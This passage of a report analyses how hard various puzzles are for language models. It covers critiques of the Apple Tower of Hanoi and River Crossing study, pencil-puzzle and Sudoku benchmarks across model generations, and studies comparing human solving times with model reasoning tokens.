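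Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, which left out towers of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that on the eight-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Cutting an answer short would not explain an illegal move that early.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the output limit was not the main cause. However, the model still had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk solution right, so the test did not remove this other difficulty of long solutions. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving disks legally back and forth without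 getting closer to the goal.

Lawsen's second objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross safely, but the original test included puzzles with more pairs and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles as well. They noted that most models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

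Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, or with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The four-person boat removes the need to search. One pair can ferry the others across, taking one pair at a time and returning together for the next. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no position is unsafe. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings, close to the 255 moves of the eight-disk tower that the same model could not solve reliably. Increasing *N* can therefore make River Crossing longer without making it harder, but a much smaller puzzle can be difficult if the boat has one seat fewer.

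Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair puzzle, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it in all ten attempts. River Crossing was therefore hard for the models in the Apple study, but not for every leading model, even in 2025. Ten attempts is a small sample, however, and Gemini's result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

Lawsen's third objection was about the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, but there were too few trials to give a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

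A model can show that it knows the method by writing a program, but it has to list the moves to show that it can carry the method out. A difficulty profile should list the two results separately, as with ARC-style puzzles that ask for a Python program instead of a grid.

Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for a solution with the minimum number of moves, which is much harder to find than just a valid one, while the simulator accepted any valid solution. The prompt in the later version of the Apple paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

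### What remained of the Apple result

Shojaee and colleagues gave two further arguments that the models failed because of trouble carrying out steps, rather than trouble finding a solution or bad luck. First, they put a solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. This is good evidence for Hanoi, where the method gives each move in turn. It is weaker evidence for Checker Jumping, where the method was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, because the models still had to do that search themselves.

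Second, they made DeepSeek-R1 always output its most probable next token, which removes the randomness in its answers. It still failed at eight disks, so unlucky random choices can't be the only cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and those mistakes still accumulate over a long solution.

The Hanoi result therefore held up for these models, which could not reliably produce 255 correct moves even with enough space. The River Crossing result held up only for some models and only for the solvable sizes. Neither result establishes a general limit on reasoning, because Hanoi mainly tests long, accurate execution and River Crossing depends heavily on the size of the boat.

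Later tests separate these demands more clearly. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the method and asks for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, so the answer is short even though the tower is large. *LEAD* (2026) also supplies the best strategy and has the model write down the position after each move. This makes it possible to distinguish a wrong move from a correct move followed by a mistake about where the disks are.

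### Longer solutions and newer models

By November 2025, a system built from language models had solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error, according to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Even a 50% chance of finishing without an error would require an average of fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves. Language models can therefore take part in very long solutions if the system around them keeps errors from accumulating, but this does not mean that one model could write out the whole solution by itself.

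For single models, the results from 2026 depend on the puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine types of puzzle, still reports a sharp collapse on Hanoi once a solution becomes too long for the model to track. On Blocks World, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 often reached the shortest possible solution. On harder puzzles, its performance became unstable instead of dropping suddenly to zero.

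The same study rewrote Blocks World as an abstract problem about changing a graph, to check whether models relied on having seen the familiar version. Companies have since released stronger models, so the puzzle sizes at which the models it tested failed are not the limits of current models.

### Small models trained on the same four puzzles

Training small models on a known set of examples removes most of the uncertainty about what they have seen. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two older models, T5-small and GPT-2, on versions of the four Apple puzzles to predict the next position in a shortest solution. The models trained on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and were tested on unused puzzles of those sizes and on sizes 8 to 10.

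The table gives the best result for each puzzle. The last column is a fresh calculation from the paper's counts of puzzles and moves.

| Puzzle | Success, sizes 1–7 | Success, sizes 8–10 | Average moves per puzzle, sizes 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block World | 97.3% | 81.0% | 5.9 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.1% | 0.0% | 35.3 |
| Checkers Jumping | 1.1% | 0.1% | 28.4 |
| River Crossing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5 |

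River Crossing has the shortest solutions and the worst results, so solution length cannot fully explain difficulty. Its solutions are short because many puzzles start with some pairs already across. Mannem and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the work needed to check a move. A solver has to check everyone on both banks and in the boat, whereas in Block World it needs to look only at the tops of two stacks. With five pairs, there can be 175 ways to load the boat, including unsafe ones.

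This explanation fits the larger puzzles better than the smallest. With only one pair, the two people cross together and there is no other agent to avoid. Given how the researchers divided the puzzles, the test should have included at least one of these, but no model solved any. Something other than the safety rule must have caused that failure, perhaps how the puzzle is written or how the model learned to take turns between the banks.

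The Hanoi score is also hard to interpret. Only the starting and finishing pegs vary, so each size has six puzzles, and the test for sizes 1 to 7 had nine. The best model solved one, which had a single disk and took one move. At the paper's example error rate of 5% per move, the paper's formula for accumulating errors predicts 86% success with two disks. The model's failure at that size suggests it never learned the method, possibly because it had only 33 puzzles to learn from.

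Mannem and colleagues argue that T5-small did better because its architecture lets it compare the current position with the goal before it starts writing. But without pretraining on ordinary text, T5-small scored zero on Block World too, while GPT-2, also without pretraining, reached 21.8% after training on the same puzzles. With only two models, it is difficult to separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

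How a model receives the puzzle may also matter. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) studies networks that write out intermediate computation and receive it in a structured form. In one set of BlocksWorld tests, networks trained on 30 or more examples solved every test puzzle of sizes 6 to 23. A low score on larger puzzles can therefore reflect a particular training method rather than a limit on what a transformer can learn.

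### Easy steps, but many of them

Tower of Hanoi takes many moves to solve but doesn't require search, and the same can be true of ordinary tasks. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated problems that are easy for people but tedious, such as counting words, evaluating logical statements and planning trips. They lengthened most of these problems without changing the kind of reasoning required, and tested 20 problems at each setting.

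In the counting task, a model passed a problem if it answered correctly at least once in five attempts. When the task changed from counting one word in a short paragraph to counting six words in a paragraph about three times as long, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 100% to 30%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 95% to 35%. OpenAI's o1 dropped only from 100% to 95%, but it fell below 40% when those longer paragraphs grew more than tenfold. If attempts are independent, a 40% pass rate means about a 10% chance of success on each attempt.

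Difficulty also depended on the model. In the longer paragraphs, GPT-4o passed every test with one word to count but only 15% of those with one letter, while o1 passed every test of both kinds. Letters are harder to count because a token usually contains several of them, but o1 evidently overcame this by reasoning.

Malek and colleagues found the same general decline in performance with length as the Apple researchers, but accepted some criticisms of that study. They say Lawsen's comment began as a joke but contained some legitimate points. They trace the failures to several causes, including small errors that accumulate, relevant details missed in a long text, and guesses made instead of the full calculation.

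They also took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small change. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour, and the answer is no. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and all 30 turn maroon.

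The models did well on the original puzzles but often failed the trivial versions, sometimes by repeating steps from the harder solution. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the story, for example to football fans who switch teams. The trivial puzzles need fewer steps and less search than the originals, so by either measure of size they should be easier. Familiarity with the originals would explain why the models failed them. This makes the Apple researchers' explanation based on training data more plausible, but it doesn't show that this was why their models failed at River Crossing.

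## Pencil puzzles: how profiles change as models improve

Most of the comparisons so far involve models of roughly the same age. Pencil puzzles, which are grid logic puzzles such as Sudoku, help to show whether the types that are hard for one generation of models are still hard for the next. The solver shades cells, draws a loop or fills in numbers until the grid satisfies every rule, and usually only one solution exists. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from complete failure to perfect scores, and puzzle types can't be ranked by difficulty when a model solves none of the puzzles or all of them.

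### Twenty varieties, almost all at zero until 2025

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles, 15 from each of 20 varieties. The puzzles were designed by people and come from puzz.link, a Japanese puzzle community, so no generator can supply more of the same kind. For each variety, Waugh chose the five puzzles with the fewest moves, five from the middle and the five with the most. The models received the board as text and had to return all their moves in a single answer.

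GPT-4o solved none of the 300 puzzles, so its difficulty profile is zero for all 20 varieties. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved two. In 2025, o3 solved nine, so it must have scored zero on at least 11 varieties. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 27.3% of the puzzles, GPT-5.2 27.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.0%.

Reasoning effort affected scores more than model version did. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the puzzles with reasoning switched off and 27.0% at maximum effort. At medium effort, GPT-5 solved 6.0% and GPT-5.2 solved 9.3%. A profile full of zeros may therefore result from a low reasoning setting.

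Waugh also ran an interactive test in which models made moves, used a program to check which rules the board was breaking, and corrected their mistakes. Waugh's company, Approximate Labs, gave the top three models 84 puzzles in this format. GPT-5.2 scored 56.0% on them, compared with 20.2% when it had to answer the same puzzles in one go.

The table gives the best result any single model achieved on each variety. A puzzle appears to count as solved if the model solved it in either test.

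| Solved, out of 15 | Varieties and best model |
|---|---|
| 15 | Norinori (GPT-5.2) |
| 13 | Shikaku (GPT-5.2) |
| 11 | LITS (GPT-5.2) |
| 10 | Masyu, Tapa (GPT-5.2); Hitori, Light Up (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 7 | Firefly (GPT-5.2) |
| 6 | Yajilin (GPT-5.2); Nurimisaki (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 5 | Sudoku, Slitherlink (GPT-5.2); Nurikabe (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 4 | Kurodoko (GPT-5.2); Nurimaze (Claude Opus 4.6) |
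| 3 | Sashigane (GPT-5.2) |
| 2 | Country (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| 1 | Double Choco, Heyawake, Shakashaka (GPT-5.2) |

In Norinori, the easiest variety, the solver shades pairs of neighbouring cells so that each outlined region contains exactly two shaded cells. In Shakashaka, one of the three hardest, the solver places triangles so that every unshaded area forms a rectangle, which may be tilted by 45 degrees. In Double Choco, the solver divides the grid into regions, each with a white part and a grey part of the same shape.

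The top of this ranking is fairly secure. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, lists GPT-5.2's single-answer scores as 93.3% on Norinori and 80.0% on Shikaku, so both would lead even without the interactive test. The bottom is much less certain. One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 32%, and Sudoku's five in 15 is compatible with a rate as low as 12%. No model solved a Heyawake, Shakashaka or Sashigane puzzle in a single answer, and the interactive test included only three Heyawake and three Shakashaka puzzles, so those two varieties could have scored at most 3 out of 15. Sashigane was one of four varieties with extra puzzles in that test, which may be why it ranks higher.

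Timeouts also affect the order. At maximum effort, 132 of GPT-5.2's 300 single-answer attempts ended in a timeout or another error, mostly after hours of reasoning. It solved 81 of the other 168, or 48%. A variety that needs long reasoning will look hard even if the model would have solved it with more time.

Waugh looked for features that predict which puzzles models solve. The number of moves explained 9% of the variation in success and their variety explained 24%, but the compression ratio of the solution explained 38.5%. This ratio is the size of the list of moves after ordinary file compression, divided by its original size. Waugh interprets the result to mean that models do better when a solution repeats a pattern. However, Waugh associates repetition with a high ratio, and by this definition repetition lowers the ratio. Short files also tend to compress poorly, so the ratio may partly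 measure the length of the solution.

### Twenty-one generators at four levels

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on generated puzzles from 21 games in the Puzzles collection, which also includes the Sudoku generator described at the start. Each model was given five instances of each game at each difficulty level (Trivial, Easy, Normal and Hard). GPT-5's average fell from 84% at Trivial to 70% at Easy, 58% at Normal and 6% at Hard. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B did worse overall, and each solved at most one of the 105 Hard puzzles.

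The table gives GPT-5's results on four of the games, with the listed grid size in brackets.

| Game | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | 5/5 (4×4) | 5/5 (6×6) | 5/5 (8×8) | 0/5 (15×15) |
| Solo (Sudoku) | 5/5 (4×4) | 0/5 (9×4) | 5/5 (9×9) | 4/5 (9×9) |
| Rectangles | 0/5 (2×1) | 5/5 (5×5) | 4/5 (7×7) | 0/5 (15×15) |
| Signpost | 3/5 (2×1) | 1/5 (3×3) | 2/5 (4×4) | 0/5 (7×7) |

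In Tents, the solver places tents beside trees so that no two tents touch. The results follow the expected pattern, but the grid grows from 64 cells to 225 between the last two levels, so GPT-5's success rate could have started to fall at any size in between.

The Solo results make no sense as a measure of difficulty. All four models scored 0 out of 5 on the Easy puzzles. One such score is consistent with a true success rate of up to 52%, but four are harder to attribute to chance. The models attempted the same five puzzles, so one unusually hard batch could have lowered all four scores, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved every Solo puzzle at the levels on either side. The answer format cannot fully explain the zeros, because the same instructions worked for the 4×4 and 9×9 grids. The program's difficulty label cannot explain them either, because it is the same for the first three levels.

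The most likely cause is a faulty setting. A Sudoku grid has to be square, but the paper lists the Easy grid as 9×4. If that is not a misprint, the puzzles could not satisfy the rules in the prompt. GPT-5 generated only about 800 tokens per Easy puzzle, fewer than on the 4×4 puzzles, perhaps because it quickly stopped trying to solve them. The other models generated between 19,000 and 45,000.

The difficulty label helps explain why GPT-5 still solved four of the five Hard Sudokus. As in Reasoning Gym, "Hard" means something different in each game. In Tents, the Hard level has a larger grid but the same difficulty label as the other levels. In Solo, the Sudoku game, only the label changes, so solving the 9×9 grid by deduction takes more advanced techniques. A model may not need those techniques if it can try a digit and look for a contradiction instead.

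Rectangles and Signpost probably have faults too. All four models failed every 2×1 Rectangles puzzle, which has two cells, although GPT-5 solved all the 5×5 ones. In Signpost, the solver numbers the cells in order along a path, and the first and last numbers are given. A 2×1 puzzle is therefore already complete, yet all four models scored 3 out of 5 at that size. The instructions for Tracks and Unruly never define the symbols to use in the answer, and GPT-5 scored zero on both games at every level.

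### The order in which puzzles leave the floor

Of GPT-5's 84 scores in this suite, 71 are either 0 out of 5 or 5 out of 5. The Normal level has the most scores in between, so it is the best level for comparing rankings. The correlations below were calculated for this report from the published counts. The last column excludes the seven games that none of the four models solved at this level.

| Compared with GPT-5 at Normal | Average score | Rank correlation, 21 games | Rank correlation, 14 games |
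|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 45% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 21% | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Much of the apparent agreement comes from the seven games that none of the four models solved. These games were hard for all four at these settings, but unclear instructions may explain the failures on two of them, Tracks and Unruly. At the Hard level, DeepSeek and Qwen solved nothing, so the games can't be ranked by difficulty for either model and the correlation is undefined.

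At Normal, no model solved any puzzles in a game that a model with a higher average had failed completely. Qwen solved at least one puzzle in eight of the games. Kimi did so in those eight and four others. DeepSeek added one game to Kimi's twelve, and GPT-5 added one to DeepSeek's thirteen. If newer models improve in the same way, they should start solving puzzles from each game in a predictable order.

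Part of that order comes from the settings. The eight games that Qwen could sometimes solve average 33 cells at Normal, while the seven that none of the models solved average 87. Larger Signpost puzzles and smaller nonograms (called Pattern in this collection) could have produced a different order. The four models are also from the same period, so differences in strength between them are only a proxy for differences between generations.

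### From April to October 2026

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, provide a more direct comparison over time. They designed a small network for logic puzzles and tested leading language models on the same three benchmarks:

- Sudoku-Extreme consists of hard 9×9 Sudokus, typically with about 56 empty cells.
- Snowflake Sudoku joins several hexagons, each divided into six triangular cells. The numbers 1 to 6 must each appear once in every hexagon and once around every point where three hexagons meet.
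- Maze-Hard consists of 30×30 mazes in which the shortest route is at least 110 steps long. The solver has to return the whole maze with a shortest route marked.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each attempted 200 puzzles per benchmark and solved none. In October, three newer models each attempted 50 per benchmark. The table gives their success rates, with average output tokens per puzzle in brackets.

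| Model (October 2026) | Snowflake Sudoku | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% (3,797) | 54% (50,794) | 26% (14,319) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (2,303) | 68% (28,336) | 26% (11,906) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% (2,447) | 44% (18,797) | 12% (11,457) |

The benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for all three newer models, and each model scores higher on Sudoku than on the mazes by about three standard errors or more. The nine April scores were all zero, so nobody could have used them to rank the benchmarks or to predict that Snowflake Sudoku would soon be nearly solved while most of the mazes remained unsolved.

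The change may not be entirely due to better models. The Snowflake puzzles in April came from an earlier version of the generator, which used one fixed layout for each puzzle size. Some of them also had extra numbers filled in, which should have made them easier. In October, Davis and colleagues used only puzzles in which every given number was needed, and left out any that the two simplest Sudoku techniques could solve. GPT-6 Astra needed only about 2,300 tokens for each of these newer puzzles, so it would be surprising if GPT-5.4 failed 200 of the older ones through lack of ability.

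The reasoning settings may explain some of the difference. Davis and colleagues set reasoning effort to "high" in October but do not state the setting for April. In Waugh's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the April models, scored 0.3% without extended thinking and 27.3% with it. If the April runs used little or no reasoning, near-zero scores would be expected.

Many of the October failures on Sudoku-Extreme were missing answers. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit of 100,000 output tokens on 14 puzzles, while 6 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's ended in a provider error. Among completed answers, Claude was right 75% of the time, Astra 77% and Sol 56%, so most of Astra's lead over Claude disappears. These percentages probably overstate the accuracy of all three models, because the missing answers are likely to be for the hardest puzzles. When a model returned a wrong grid, it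 had usually repeated a digit in a row, column or box.

On Maze-Hard, each model returned between 14 and 21 routes that reached the goal but were too long. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. Claude could have scored up to 62% on the mazes if all its malformed answers had otherwise contained a shortest route, which is unlikely. That would be above its 54% on Sudoku, so the order of the two benchmarks depends partly on how accurately a model copies out a maze.

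None of the three benchmarks is hard for every kind of system. The paper's own network keeps track of which values are still possible in each cell, eliminates some, and guesses when it gets stuck. With 800,000 parameters and 1,000 training puzzles, it solved 99.99% of Sudoku-Extreme. A larger version solved 99.8% of Maze-Hard at its best point in training.

Current language models also seem to find the same individual puzzles hard. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) tests nine models on human-written riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles from an online forum. GPT-6.1, the best of the nine, solved 74.8% of a shared set of 255 puzzles, and all nine failed on 17. The models' failures were strongly correlated, but this doesn't show which types of puzzle are hardest.

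### Floor, transition and ceiling

In one side experiment, Davis and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to complete Sudokus without any written reasoning. They trained and tested each copy on grids with a fixed number of empty cells. The success rate fell from 98.6% with one empty cell to 84.1% with four, 55.9% with 16 and 8.7% with 32. It was zero on the original Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, which have 45 to 64 empty cells.

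When scores are zero, a profile shows only that the puzzles were too hard under the test conditions. A score of 0 out of 200, like those from April, limits the true success rate to about 1.8%, but a model that comes close to solving the puzzles can get the same score as one that makes no progress. Sometimes the cause is a limit on output length. On five of the Hard games in the Puzzles suite, Kimi K2 averaged exactly 65,536 tokens, which suggests that it reached the limit on every attempt.

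Other measures can still vary when a model gets a perfect score. GPT-5 scored 5 out of 5 on nine of the games at the Normal level, but its token counts ranged from about 7,250 for Solo to 39,900 for Dominosa. The higher count may mean that Dominosa is harder, but a large grid or repeated checking can also make an answer longer.

Berdoz and colleagues developed another measure that still varies at perfect accuracy. They break a model's written reasoning into separate claims and link each claim to the ones it follows from. The efficiency of the reasoning is then

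η = (log |*V*| − *H*) / (log |*V*| − log |*C*\*|),

where |*V*| is the number of claims, *H* measures how widely the reasoning spreads over them, and |*C*\*| is the smallest number of claims that states the solution. A value near 1 means that the reasoning concentrates on a few claims. Among solved Tents puzzles, efficiency differed between models and grid sizes even where every answer was right, and it was almost unrelated to the number of tokens (a correlation of −0.05). It describes how a model reasons, however, and the published analysis covers only Tents, so it cannot yet rank one game against another.

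Success rates can rank puzzle types only between these extremes, and the range of difficulty this covers shifts as models improve. The October models have passed it on Snowflake Sudoku and are now within it on the other two benchmarks. Larger Snowflake puzzles could bring GPT-6 Astra's score below 100% again, but older models would probably fail all of them. To follow a ranking across model generations, an evaluator needs settings for each generator spaced closely enough that, on at least one, the old and new models both solve some but not all of the puzzles. The jump from 64 to 225 cells in Tents is too large for that.

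## People and models on the same puzzle families

Even when a model solves every puzzle, the length of its reasoning varies from puzzle to puzzle, as does the time people need. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, 2026) used both measures to compare people with three leading models on puzzles that nearly all of them can solve. Within a puzzle type, mostly the same puzzles were harder for both people and models, but the order of difficulty across types was very different.

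### Five families of easy puzzles

The main part of the study has 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families:

- Arithmetic: combine four whole numbers from 1 to 13 to make 24, using each number once.
- Maze: find a shortest route, between 8 and 13 moves long, on a grid of 6×6 to 8×8 cells.
- Rooks: place rooks on a board of 4×4 to 6×6 squares, one fewer than it has rows, so that no two share a row or column and none stands on a forbidden square.
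- Minesweeper: point to one hidden cell that the visible numbers prove to be safe (or, in some puzzles, to be a mine).
- Sudoku: point to one empty cell where a given digit would break no rule. This is far less work than completing the grid.

The study tested 521 adults in the United States. Of these, 104 attempted all 100 main puzzles, and the other 417 attempted variants, such as mirrored boards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash received the same boards as images. Each model attempted every puzzle 100 times under each combination of prompt and effort setting.

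Every puzzle has between three and eight correct answers, because Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know which one a solver picks. On a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (all answers equally often), people averaged 0.82, Claude 0.48, Gemini 0.45 and GPT 0.29. Some of this gap is expected, because 104 different people should vary more than 100 runs of one model. But the models' choices were also more similar to each other than to people's. Mirroring the board strongly shifted the models' choices, while people's choices depended more on the puzzle they had just solved. So solvers that are equally accurate may work in different ways.

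People solved 90.5% of the main puzzles, and at least 98% of the models' answers were valid, so success rates say little about difficulty here. The researchers instead took the median time of people's correct answers and the median number of reasoning tokens behind a model's valid ones. For solver *s* and puzzle *t*,

difficulty(*s*, *t*) = ln median(*s*, *t*) − the average of ln median(*s*, ·) over all 100 puzzles.

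A score of 0.69 means the solver used twice as many seconds or tokens on a puzzle as on a typical one.

### Agreement within each family

The table shows the correlations between these scores across the 20 puzzles in each family. The last column, calculated for this report, is the average of the paper's figures for the three pairs of models.

| Family | People and GPT | People and Claude | People and Gemini | Two models, average |
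|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Maze | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Rooks | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Minesweeper | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Sudoku | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| **Average** | **0.59** | **0.72** | **0.62** | **0.68** |

Averaged over the families, people agree with each model about as well as the models agree with each other (correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 across the three pairs of models). Human solving times predict Claude's token counts as well as the other models' token counts do, with average correlations of 0.72 for people, 0.71 for GPT and 0.72 for Gemini.

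The two lowest figures, for GPT on Sudoku and Gemini on Arithmetic, have wide intervals (−0.32 to 0.58 for GPT). In both cases, the model's token counts also agree poorly with those of the other two models, so its counts are the unusual ones.

Board size may produce much of the agreement between people and models. A 6×6 Rooks board takes almost any solver longer than a 4×4 one, and the family with the highest correlations has three board sizes. Arithmetic always has four numbers, and its average correlation with people, 0.47, is the lowest of the five families. Larger boards are harder, but a designer who already knows each board's size would learn less from human times than the table suggests. Correlations among boards of equal size would show how much human times add beyond size.

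### Opposite orders across families

When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and models turned negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.32 depending on the model. Correlations between models were still high, at 0.76 to 0.88. People took the longest on arithmetic, but every model used the fewest tokens on it. The models used the most tokens on mazes, which people solved faster than the average puzzle.

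An invented example with two families shows how both results can be true at once.

| Puzzle (invented data) | People, seconds | Model, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 1 | 40 | 100 |
| Arithmetic 2 | 50 | 200 |
| Arithmetic 3 | 60 | 300 |
| Maze 1 | 10 | 400 |
| Maze 2 | 20 | 500 |
| Maze 3 | 30 | 600 |

Within each family, every extra 10 seconds goes with an extra 100 tokens, so the correlation is exactly 1. But the Arithmetic puzzles average 50 seconds and 200 tokens, while the mazes average 20 seconds and 500 tokens. This difference between the families outweighs the positive correlation within them, so the correlation over all six puzzles is −0.54. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

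In the real data, people and models agreed at least weakly within every family, which raises the pooled correlation. The correlation between the family averages must therefore be even more negative than the pooled one.

Human times are a rough guide for sorting one generator's instances from easy to hard for a model, but not for choosing which generators to include in a hard benchmark. At least with these five, choosing by human times would favour Arithmetic, the family that takes the models the least work. A single correlation over a mixed set is a poor guide to either decision because it changes with the choice of families. Evaluators should report agreement within generators separately from agreement between generator averages.

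The negative figure also comes from only five families. If people's order and the models' shared order were unrelated, the family hardest for people would still be the easiest for models one time in five.

An earlier comparison found the opposite result across puzzle types. In 2025, neuroscientists at MIT gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic was the least demanding type for both groups and ARC tasks were the most demanding. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 within types and a correlation of 0.97 across types for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1. The within-type average is close to the Stanford averages, but the across-type correlation has the opposite sign from Stanford's.

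These studies use the word "arithmetic" for two different puzzles. The MIT problems were ordinary sums with two or three numbers, which need no search. In the Stanford version, the solver must find a combination that makes 24, and people may try many before one works. The MIT puzzle types also vary much more in how much work they take, from a simple sum to an ARC grid, and differences that large probably affect any solver. The Stanford puzzles are all short, so differences between people and models can have more effect on the order of difficulty.

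### Are tokens comparable to seconds?

Human response time includes reading the board and entering the answer. A model's reasoning tokens don't include these steps, but a model that receives a maze as an image may have to describe the walls in words before it can plan a route, whereas a person can see them. These extra steps add a similar amount of time or tokens to every puzzle in a family, so they hardly affect the ranking within it, but they can change how the family ranks against others. The high token counts for Maze may therefore partly reflect the image format.

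The time limit probably didn't cause the reversal. People had 120 seconds per puzzle, and the median includes only correct answers, so it leaves out the slowest attempts. That makes the hardest puzzles look easier for people than they are. If Arithmetic lost the most attempts this way, its true lead would be larger.

The instructions to the models are a more serious concern. The difficulty scores come from the low effort setting, with a prompt that asks for "the first correct answer that comes to mind". With more effort, a model might check its sums repeatedly and close the gap between Arithmetic and Maze. Wang and colleagues also ran the models at medium effort and with a prompt to answer as a human participant would. They used these runs to study which answers the models chose, and found that the choices did not consistently become more human. The responses are public, so anyone can recalculate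 the difficulty scores for the other settings.

Hu and Wang tested whether effort affects the match between tokens and time by running two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the MIT problem types. The correlation across types stayed at about 0.89, and the correlations within types hardly changed either. But the setting barely changed the number of tokens, especially on arithmetic, so it could hardly have changed the correlations. The result is therefore weak evidence that the match holds for models whose reasoning does get longer with more effort. Effort mattered far more for GPT-5.2 on Waugh's pencil puzzles.

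Some critics doubt that token counts measure effort. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and found that this barely changed accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit ones, although people took longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn to write more on harder problems because their training examples are longer for those problems.

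Hu and Wang disagree that the lengths are just a habit of style. They compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, for instance without and with carrying, and the harder version received more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. This shows that token counts respond to fairly fine differences in difficulty, but it doesn't rule out the training explanation, which could also account for differences between families. If worked examples of mazes in the training data are long and worked sums are short, a model may reproduce those lengths whatever the puzzle requires.

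Token counts also vary between runs. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people and eight models which of two explanations better fits the beginning and end of a short story. The correlation between tokens and human time ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 with one run per item and the effect of text length removed. It rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B when Arthur introduced randomness into the model's answers and averaged 25 runs. The Stanford medians come from 100 runs each, so this noise should affect them little.

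### Agreement measured by accuracy

Comparing success rates avoids the problem of units, but it requires puzzles that people and models both sometimes fail. Arthur's 160 story items meet this condition, since people chose correctly 78.8% of the time. The share of models that got an item right correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, again allowing for length. On items that at least three quarters of the models failed, people scored 48.7%, about the same as guessing. Some of those items may have a debatable answer, which would lead both people and models to be marked wrong.

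People and models agree less on word puzzles. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models at various settings on 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which solvers make words from seven letters, always using the central one. They also had success rates from 10,000 people for each puzzle.

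The rank correlation between the words people missed and the words a model missed ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. The correlation between models averaged 0.46, but this doesn't show that models have more in common with one another than with people. The first figure compares 2,710 individual words, while the second compares overall scores on 58 puzzles, a mismatch Tuck and Verma acknowledge. Each puzzle score combines dozens of words, which removes much of the noise, so the second correlation would probably be higher even if people and models found exactly the same words hard.

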